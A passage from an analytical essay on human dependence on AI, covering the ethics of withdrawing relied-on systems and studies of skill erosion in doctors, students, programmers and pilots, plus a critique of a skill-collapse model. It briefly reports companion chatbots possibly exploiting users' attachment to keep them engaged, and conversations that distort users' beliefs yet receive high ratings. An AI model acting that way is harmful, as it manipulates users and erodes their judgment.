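They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person, which would make withdrawing a system that someone depends on more serious. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) reports a similar case, based on interviews over six years with a woman whose brain implant predicted her epileptic seizures. She felt more capable with the implant and suffered lasting trauma after doctors removed it. This is only one patient, and a device in the brain is a much closer attachment than a chatbot on a phone.

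Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, examined the same woman's case, calling her patient R and stressing that she lost the implant against her will. They conclude that researchers had a duty to keep such a device working even if it only supported her mind, and a stricter duty if it was part of her mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who disrupts an AI reasoning aid, even one that is mere scaffolding, owes users a justification in proportion to what they lose. So there is no need to settle whether a tool is part of the user's mind before recognizing these obligations. If the extended mind argument succeeds, it excuses the user's faded skill but also increases the supplier's responsibility.

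### Whether people would approve

There are two reasons to ask whether the people affected by a change would endorse it. They know things about their own lives that no outside expert does, and it is somewhat presumptuous for one person to decide for everyone, as King Thamus does in Plato's *Phaedrus* when he judges writing on behalf of all Egypt. But it is hard to decide when to ask them.

People asked beforehand do not yet know what living with the technology is like. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses patients who agree to an experimental implant and to its removal when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be fully valid when the patient gives it, but deny that it settles whether doctors may remove the device years later, after she has come to act through it and knows what she would be losing.

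Asking people afterwards is flawed for a different reason, because they may have adjusted their wants to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called such wants *adaptive preferences*. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. His dislike cannot justify keeping the grapes from him, since he dislikes them only because he believes he cannot have them. Yet if satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping them from him does him no harm. If people's wants adapted completely, they would approve of any arrangement, and their approval would give no reason to choose one over another.

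Leo, the invented analyst who has never written a report without AI, may say that he never wanted to learn how, and he may be right. But he might have been just as pleased if the firm had taught him to.

Not every adapted want is suspect. A Buddhist who works at wanting less has chosen to change, while the fox's wants changed without his noticing. Some philosophers think an adapted want is reasonable if the person still stands by it on reflection. The firm could get a more informative answer from Leo by having him write reports by hand for a month, with some training, before asking him again.

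Ratings from AI users also suggest some caution about approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Where a distortion had apparently taken place, ratings were still above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted value judgments and actions. One reading is that people notice when they have acted badly on advice but not when they have come to believe something false. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

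People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a change merely because they are used to the old way. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Among those with reliable power, 60.2% preferred to keep what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred to keep what they had and only 5.8% wanted the better service at its higher price. Unless the two groups happened to have different tastes, many of these people were choosing what they were used to.

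Bostrom and Ord's remedy is the *reversal test*. People who think that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad should consider changing it in the other direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is the best one. Very few of the many values a quantity can take are optimal, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them.

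Suppose pupils at a school write 30% of their essays with AI, and the head teacher opposes a rise to 50%. Would she think a fall to 10% was an improvement? If so, she consistently prefers less AI use. If she thinks 10% would also be worse, she needs a reason for favouring 30%, a figure nobody chose. The same question can be put to the managers of a firm that has used AI for years who cannot imagine using less.

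Someone who wants to keep dependence at its current level may well have a reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden of changing, or the risk of a very bad outcome, can justify keeping things as they are, and that their test is less decisive for large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose, and that they missed another way to answer it. With dependence, the risk of a very bad outcome is often real, since going from 90% to 100% may remove the last people who remember how to do the work.

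Bostrom and Ord also offer a *double reversal test*, which is less convincing for dependence because reluctance to go back can be a symptom of the dependence. Imagine that illness keeps half of a court's interpreters at home for a year, and the court fills the gap with machine translation. If the court should keep the machine translation after the interpreters recover, Bostrom and Ord would see a strong case for having introduced it even without the illness. But the court might keep it because it works well, or because the court has closed the interpreters' office and can't easily reopen it.

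### Whether a usable exit remains

The best argument for requiring an exit is that any forecast about AI may be wrong, and an exit limits the damage when it is. This test also requires less agreement than the others, since people who disagree about whether AI is good for an office can agree that the office should be able to stop using it.

Dependence on a technology isn't necessarily harmful, even when people can't stop using it. A patient who needs insulin for life can't give it up, but a second manufacturer and a supply in the fridge protect her by making her less dependent on any one supplier. Being able to switch companies matters more when people can't stop using the technology.

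A person who can delete an app at any time also lacks a usable exit if they keep deciding to stop and keep coming back. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) defines problematic use by whether a person can regulate their engagement with the system at all.

### Who decides and who pays

The office with the unreliable AI system had good reason to buy a fallback only because it bore the cost of the outages. Suppose its clients instead bear 4,500 of the 5,000 that each bad day costs. The office's own expected loss is then 2.5 a day. A fallback at 10 a day would save the office and its clients a combined 22.5 a day, but the office would get at most 2.5 of that, so it will not buy one.

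*The ethics of explantation* describes a trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, in which an implant sends electrical pulses into the brain. Some participants improved and wanted to keep their implants, but could do so only if they or a donor paid. The project covered only removal or a rechargeable battery, and most sponsors of such trials reportedly do not cover even that. These patients were free to stop the treatment but had no right to continue it.

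As a general rule, though, the test is too strict. Airline passengers suffer most of the harm in a crash and have no control over the aircraft, but they accept this because the pilot is on board too and because regulators and courts penalize airlines for carelessness. The bioethicist Joseph Fins has proposed a similar arrangement for implants, under which researchers and sponsors would remain responsible for a patient's care and its costs after the trial. This would give them a financial reason not to abandon the patient, who still would not control the device.

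### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. Whether one is worth having depends largely on what it replaces. A housebound widower who would otherwise speak to nobody may benefit a great deal. A teenager who would otherwise be out with friends may lose both their company and practice at getting on with people, which he will need everywhere else. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites studies in which people withdrew from human relationships as they became more involved with a companion, though loneliness could have come first. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists damage to human relationships as a possible effect, but treats its causal claims as hypotheses for future trials.

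Users' approval is especially weak evidence that dependence on AI companions is harmless. A man who says he prefers his companion to other people may mean it, or he may have decided that people are not worth the trouble only after they stopped calling. The reversal test helps guard against the opposite prejudice, that such dependence must be harmful. Under this test, someone who thinks more time with companions would be bad for lonely people should also say whether less would be good for them.

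Some users apparently become attached to an AI system but can still leave it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites an earlier study in which people became more attached to one over five weeks of social and emotional use without becoming more dependent on it, though five weeks is a short time for a relationship to develop. A rival product may be little help to users who are dependent, because they want one particular companion, and some are distressed even by a temporary outage.

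Companions do worst on control. The company sets the price and can change the companion's personality or end the service, which can leave the user grieving. It may also profit from the user's attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that systems may exploit users' reliance to keep them engaged. Much of this could change without anyone losing a companion. For instance, companies could be required to give long notice before a change and let users take their conversation history to another service. That might be enough for the widower. It would also make the teenager's companion more dependable, but he would still be missing evenings with his friends.

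### Machine translation

Machine translation is much safer for most private uses. Someone who uses it to read a letter from a cousin abroad would usually not have hired a translator, so she can now read the letter and loses nothing. She would surely approve of relying on it, and hardly anyone would object. Several companies offer the service, so she can switch providers.

A hospital might use the same software to explain medicines to patients who do not speak the local language. Each use saves an interpreter's fee, but one mistranslated dose could do harm that far outweighs the savings from many uses. The patient cannot check the translation because he does not know the local language, and the doctor usually does not know the patient's. Translating the text back into the original language catches only some errors. The patient's approval means little if his only alternative was no explanation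 at all. The hospital can stop using the software only while interpreters are available, and fewer people will train as interpreters if hospitals stop paying them.

When a hospital chooses to replace interpreters with translation software, it keeps the savings, while the patient bears the risk of mistranslated instructions for a medication. The hospital could fix most of this by having an interpreter check any translation where a mistake might injure someone, and by compensating patients who are still injured. That would use some of the savings but keep a few interpreters employed.

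## What happens to skills when AI does the work

Using AI can change people's skills in three ways. A doctor who used to spot tumours unaided may get worse at it, which is skill erosion. A student who has always had AI may never learn to solve equations. A programmer may forget how to write code but become good at telling an AI system what to write and checking the result, so one skill replaces another.

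Erosion, failure to learn, and replacement each need a different test. To show erosion, researchers have to measure the same people, or comparable people, before they start using AI. To show that people failed to learn a skill, they need a similar group who learned without AI. To show replacement, they have to test both the old skill and the new one, which hardly anyone has done. People can probably regain a lost skill faster than they can learn one they never had, because relearning tends to be faster than learning the first time.

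### Doctors looking for tumours

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the clinics randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI (226 of 795).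 Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI (186 of 734) and 22.4% of those without it (145 of 648).

In the notation used for Dana and her colleagues, B is 28.4, A is 25.3 and C is 22.4, so

2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

The withdrawal loss is only 2.9 percentage points, although the apparent erosion of skill is 6 points. The loss is smaller than the erosion because the doctors did worse with AI than they had before they started using it, which makes the "benefit" of AI negative.

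This is odd, because AI usually helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. The Polish doctors' own skill may have fallen, with AI making up for half the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both later figures. If the doctors at their old level of skill would have found adenomas in only 25.4% of the later patients, then half of the 6-point drop came from the change in patients rather than a loss of skill.

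The evidence of erosion is the fall from B to C, which is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in the clinics at the same time could have contributed to it. Randomisation doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the comparison between A and C, where the difference is small enough to arise by chance about one time in five. Patients' ages matter a lot, for example. The Hospitalist reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. If doctors find adenomas in 15% of younger patients, that implies they find them in about 39% of older ones, and a 10-point fall in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by 2.4 points.

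Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI. The detection rate fell at every clinic, though by very different amounts. These results make skill erosion more plausible, but the researchers could not adjust for factors they didn't record, such as how rushed the doctors were.

The doctors kept using AI with other patients throughout, so 22.4% was their detection rate between uses of AI, not after losing access to it. Nobody then removed the system to see whether the rate recovered.

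In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having previously performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial counted polyps (growths of any kind) at least 5 mm across, so its rates are not directly comparable with those in the Polish study, but the changes in the rates are.

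| Doctors | B | A | C | Withdrawal loss (A − C) | Benefit (A − B) | Skill erosion (B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 3.2 | 7.6 | −4.4 |
| The same, with each doctor's share of the work held constant | 31.9 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 1.8 |

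The 4.4-point rise in the inexperienced doctors' overall rate reflects a change in who did the colonoscopies, not an improvement in skill. The three doctors with the lowest rates before AI did 44% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and only 12% in the last. If each doctor had kept the same share throughout, the final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below where the group started. That figure is rough, since two of the three did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for who did each colonoscopy, shows practically no change. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a shift like this can look like learning or, in other cases, like a loss of skill.

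The Norwegian results make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit both sets of results. However, they did not test their doctors without AI during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether unaided detection declined in the first place. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not fall after AI was introduced, but it ran for three years, and doctors may improve enough over that time to hide a decline.

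Doctors still need to know where to point the camera, even in a clinic where the AI is always on, because the software can mark only what the camera shows.

### Students who practise with a chatbot

Learning a skill is easier to study than losing one, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops.

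Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The remaining classes had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Adding the estimated effects to the average of the classes without AI gives these scores out of 100:

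| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both chatbots successful. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

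Bastani and colleagues found little sign that GPT Base harmed students by teaching them mistakes, even though it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. When GPT Base tended to get the reasoning wrong on a practice problem, its users did no worse than expected on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors, which students could have caught, lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, so most students seem to have been copying its answers. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem and might make copying more tempting.

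GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the correct solutions, and it gave hints instead of revealing them. The experiment therefore can't show for certain that the hints made the difference, though the evidence of copying suggests they did.

These students failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had, except perhaps where the sessions went over old material. They still needed the skill for their grades and for later mathematics. But the exam came straight after the practice, and Bastani and colleagues did not test whether the gap closed once the students did some exercises themselves. It may well have closed if missing an hour's practice was the only problem.

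### When students learn more with AI

Other students have learned more with AI, including from ordinary chatbots without special instructions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed AI in some rooms and forbade it in others. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

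Students without AI scored 56.3% on the first test, and those who had been allowed it scored 6.7 points more. A week later the first group had dropped to 49.5%, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating, which was more common in the AI group, could explain up to a third of the initial gain.

About half of the AI users mainly asked it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work. Essays by students who had AI do the work were much better at first, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. The difference in test scores was less clear. After a week, the estimated gain was 0.29 standard deviations for students who had asked for explanations and 0.19 for those who had not, and neither was reliably different from zero. The students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

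Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The experiments differ too much for that average to mean much. Losses were most common where AI could do the practice for the student, and gains were most common where it acted as a coach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, for example, mathematics hints written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help.

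Some recent results are discouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that AI assistance made people give up sooner and perform worse on their own. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mostly among students who finished their homework suspiciously fast and with high marks.

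The setting may explain much of this disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students had to stay in a supervised room for a fixed hour, so they gained little by rushing. Students at home can use a chatbot to finish their homework sooner and move on to other things. If this is right, laboratory experiments will tend to make AI look better for learning than it is in ordinary use.

### Programmers learning something new

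Adults at work usually have to finish a job as well as learn from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest in debugging, or finding out why code fails. This makes sense because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI.

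Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
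| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who stopped to understand what they were doing learned much more, and most of them needed only a few extra minutes. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to learning, so working more slowly was apparently not enough by itself.

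The groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own method. Someone who already understood this kind of programming would have found it easier to ask good questions and also done better on the quiz. An experiment that randomly assigned programmers a method would be much more convincing.

A study that requires some people to work without AI might be hard to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway, even after a warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

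Whether these programmers needed the knowledge they missed depends on how they will work. Few people need to remember the details of Trio if an AI system can supply them, which is partly why Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz. Debugging is harder to give up because programmers need it to check code written by AI. The assistant in the study was a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when agents do the whole task. They gave the quiz immediately and did not follow up with participants, so they could not tell whether the AI group would have caught up after a week of using Trio at work.

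### New skills in place of old ones

If AI users are swapping one skill for another, tests of the old skill will make them look worse off than they are. *Verification-Conditioned Use (2026)*, an interview study of junior software developers, provides some evidence of a swap. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers had stopped asking senior colleagues which command or library to use, because AI told them. They still asked about the project's conventions, the rules of the business and the overall design of the software.

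These are more valuable things to discuss with a senior colleague, but developers can ask about design without being good at it. Most of the developers also said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. The interviews can't show whether they were better designers than juniors who had learned without AI. To find out, someone would have to give both groups a design problem and some faulty AI-written code, and compare how they did.

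Sometimes AI use builds no lasting skill of either kind. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton. Like Imran, the consultants benefited greatly from AI and lost no skills.

### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, long enough for skills to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the computers normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working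 out what to do next.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, report from this line of research that between 38% and 44% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of where the aircraft is and what it is doing. They treat the 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill, on the grounds that the pilots had once mastered the tasks, and fit a mathematical model of skill loss to it. This assumption is weak because the share of pilots who fail a test does not measure how much skill the average pilot has lost. A pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little.

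Pilots still need these skills because they have to take over when the automation fails, often at a difficult moment. Casner and colleagues' experiment did not include retraining, so it can't show how quickly practice would restore the skills.

Regulators were already worried about pilots' hand-flying skills. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually more often when conditions allowed. Since March 2019, US regulations have required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight, flying without a reliable airspeed reading, and a departure and arrival on instruments.

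There is little direct evidence that these measures work. Accident statistics are not much help, because airline crashes are rare and aircraft and training have changed in many other ways over the same period. A better study would test pilots' unaided skills before and after they began regular practice, and compare their results with those of pilots who had not yet started. Park and colleagues predict that doing a fifth of tasks without AI would preserve most of a person's skill, but their prediction comes from a simulation, not from a study of pilots.

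Hand flying may also be the wrong skill to practise, or at least not enough. If Casner and colleagues were right, pilots need less help with manual control than with navigation and planning. A pilot who steers manually along a route the computer has planned and displayed gets little practice at navigation or planning. Turning off the map would improve those skills more, though airlines would sensibly want to do this in a simulator.

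### Calculators in schools

Children mostly kept learning arithmetic after cheap calculators reached schools in the 1970s, despite the fears of many parents and teachers. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies and found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at working with pencil and paper. In fourth grade, however, when children are about nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

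Ellington reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 analysis of 54 studies. Students improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder the development of mathematical skills.

In these studies, teachers had fitted calculators into their lessons, could decide when students used them, and could put them away for a test. The results don't cover children who had a calculator and no one to teach them arithmetic. The fourth-grade result also suggests that children should learn basic arithmetic before they hand it over to a machine. Like the experiments with chatbots, the two reviews mainly compare students who had a calculator with students who did not, so they don't show how easily a child who had fallen behind could catch up.

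Adults can mostly do without long division, provided they know enough arithmetic to notice when a result is absurd. A calculator also leaves much of the mathematics to the student, who still has to read the problem and decide what to multiply by what. GPT Base, a chatbot that Turkish students used, would do all of that too, and the message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?"

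## A mathematical model of permanent skill loss

Experiments on AI and skill have followed individuals for at most a few years, so they cannot show whether a whole society could lose a skill permanently. Park, Kim and Han instead used a mathematical model in which people who hand work to AI lose skill, and people with less skill hand over more work. They conclude that human capability collapses once AI is good enough, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The feedback loop is plausible, but the claim about centuries does not follow from their equations.

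### The two equations

The model has two variables, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, the share of full competence that people have without AI. D is delegation, the share of tasks they give to AI.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The equation for H subtracts forgetting from learning. The number α sets the speed of learning. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, hence (1 − D), and they learn more slowly as they approach full competence, hence (1 − H). The term (H + ε) makes learning easier for people who already know something, as algebra helps with calculus. Without the small number ε, which is 0.01 in the simulations, people with no skill could never start learning. Forgetting happens at a rate set by β and increases with both skill and delegation.

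In the equation for D, K is the capability of the AI. People delegate more when K is above H and less when it is below, at a speed set by γ. The last term is social pressure, which has strength δ and grows as other people delegate. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

Two groups with the same AI can end up with opposite outcomes. Suppose K = 0.85 and the other parameters have Park and colleagues' baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5). Delegation then rises whenever K + D > H.

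| Group | H | D | K + D | Delegation | Skill gained per step | Skill lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, cautious | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.87 | falls | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |
| Less skilled, keener on AI | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.15 | rises | 0.0057 | 0.0072 |

The skilled group practises more, improves, and has less reason to delegate, so it moves towards full skill and no delegation. The other group moves towards no skill and full delegation, and stays there once it arrives, because nobody in it practises and even a poor AI does better than people with no skill.

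*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that a similar model has two stable outcomes with a boundary between them. It also shows that only one stable outcome remains if delegation stays fixed, so the trap requires people to keep delegating more work as their skill fades. The same is true of Park and colleagues' equations. If a rule held delegation at half of all tasks, skill would settle at about 0.41 wherever it had started, and at a fifth of all tasks it would settle at about 0.85.

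### A threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, starting with an average skill of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1. Skill ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, but at 0.162 when K was 0.90. They take the steepest part of this drop as the threshold. The threshold stayed between about 0.83 and 0.93 when they varied the speeds of learning and forgetting, social pressure, the cost of AI and the range of tasks it can do.

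Their sensitivity table does not vary people's starting skill, which strongly affects the outcome. In the equations, the high-skill outcome is stable until K reaches 1, where AI matches full human competence. Above that, only the dependent outcome remains. When Park and colleagues started a population at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02, its skill stayed near 1 for every K below 1. The 0.85 threshold therefore depends on the population as well as on AI, and a well-trained population that adopts AI slowly might pass it without losing skill.

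Park and colleagues estimate K from benchmark scores and treat the results as upper limits. GPT-4, released in March 2023, raised their estimate from 0.57 to 0.86, or to 0.83 with a lower figure for its bar exam result, and later models raised it to between 0.94 and 0.96. If these values were accurate, AI would have crossed the threshold years ago, but a score of 86% on an exam does not mean that an AI system has 86% of a competent doctor's ability.

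### What failures and practice would do

The simulations also suggest that people keep more skill if the AI sometimes fails or if a rule makes them do some tasks without it. These are the results for K = 0.90:

| Share of time or tasks without AI | Skill with random AI failures | Skill with required practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 | 0.159 |
| 10% | not reported | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.305 |
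| 25% | 0.346 | not reported |
| 40% | not reported | 0.528 |

(The practice simulations also include AI failures 5% of the time, so they start from a higher figure.)

Park and colleagues report that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability, or 0.305 instead of 0.159. People who began at 0.8 would still have lost more than 60% of their capability.

AI failures in a quarter of all steps raise skill 2.7-fold, but they also lower output. If a task is worth 0.9 when AI does it and H when a person does, average output is about 0.76, compared with 0.9 for perfectly reliable AI. A firm would do better to schedule practice on quiet days than to buy an unreliable system. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which models a firm's investment in its workers' skills, has a similar mechanism. Workers get little practice at taking over if the AI never fails, but they also get little useful output to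 learn from if it never works.

### How long recovery would take

If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears. The equation for H then has an exact solution, and the time it takes to get from no skill to half of full competence is

t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / 0.5ε] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01 this is about 4.6/α, or 92 steps when α = 0.05. Park and colleagues give about 2,000 steps, which is 1/(αε). They seem to have assumed that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, although in their own equation it speeds up as skill returns. Even at the initial speed, reaching 0.5 would take only 1,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper they report a simulated recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε, which matches the exact solution if skill starts at 0.01 instead of 0.

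The simulations count steps, not weeks or years, but neither unit produces centuries. Suppose people with a skill of 0.8 delegate everything for a decade and then stop:

- If a step is a year, their skill falls to 0.59, and they need about 20 years to get back to 0.8.
- If a step is a week, they lose practically everything, but they are back at 0.8 in a little over two years.

Permanence must therefore come from somewhere else. One possibility is that people never stop delegating. That would be a serious problem, but it concerns what people choose or feel pressed to do, and says nothing about whether they could relearn. The other possibility is that α is very small. Park and colleagues use three different values for it:

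| α | Where it comes from | Time from no skill to half of full competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumed when fitting individual skills | 4.6 units, or under five weeks for colonoscopy |
| 0.05 | Simulations | 92 steps |
| 0.013 | Fit to school mathematics scores | About 350 years, if α is a yearly rate |

Only the value from school scores, α = 0.013, gives a timescale of centuries, and it is too low to describe how people learn. With this value, a child who started school knowing no mathematics would take 350 years to become half competent. The scores come from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students of about that age gain around 20 points in a school year. The equation allows progress of at most about 0.33% of full competence a year, which is 3.3 points even if full competence means a score of 1,000.

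A country that had lost its teachers and training courses could still recover more slowly than any one person in it. Park and colleagues sensibly recommend protecting apprenticeships and documentation for this reason. But their equations represent all of this with one number, ε, and the paper has no data on how large ε is for a profession with nobody left to teach it.

### Fitting the model to data

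To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues took one measured loss for each skill and calculated β = −ln(1 − loss)/time. The last column below follows from their rates.

| Skill | Loss | Period | β | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 35 weeks |
| Finding the way without satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
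| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

A formula with one adjustable number will always fit one measurement perfectly, so these fits do not test the model. They also contain no information about recovery, because α does not appear in the formula.

The 17% loss reflects a failure to learn among the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base, and the 38% loss is the pilots' failure rate, so neither is really a loss of skill.

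The model's fit to school scores looks stronger, since it explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. But Park and colleagues used internet adoption to stand in for delegation to AI, and people use the internet for many other purposes. A close fit is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In 2025 the best and worst OECD countries were 145 points apart in mathematics, while the OECD average had fallen by only 22 points in ten years, according to the OECD (2026), so predicting that each country would repeat its previous score would also come close. And since PISA tests a new set of 15-year-olds each time, a falling average shows that pupils have learned less than earlier pupils did, not that individuals have lost skills they once had.

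Park and colleagues accept that these data can't establish a cause, and neither can the newest scores. Between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots spread, the OECD average fell by 9 points in mathematics and 14 in reading but did not change in science. Students who said they did not use AI to draft their written assignments scored higher than those who said they did, but weaker students may be more likely to ask AI for help.

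Even good records of AI use might be a poor measure of D. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their learning depended more on how much they still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. The model cannot represent this difference because people in it learn nothing from a task they delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi changed the model to let people learn from the AI's work, skill in the dependent outcome rose, but the trap remained.

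### Other models with a trap

Several researchers have modeled the feedback loop in different ways, and some of their models avoid the doubtful assumption that people need skill to gain skill. In the model from *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), anyone who stops using AI starts to improve at once. The model still has two stable outcomes, because people copy peers who do better. Someone who gives up AI does badly at first and may return to it before their skill has recovered.

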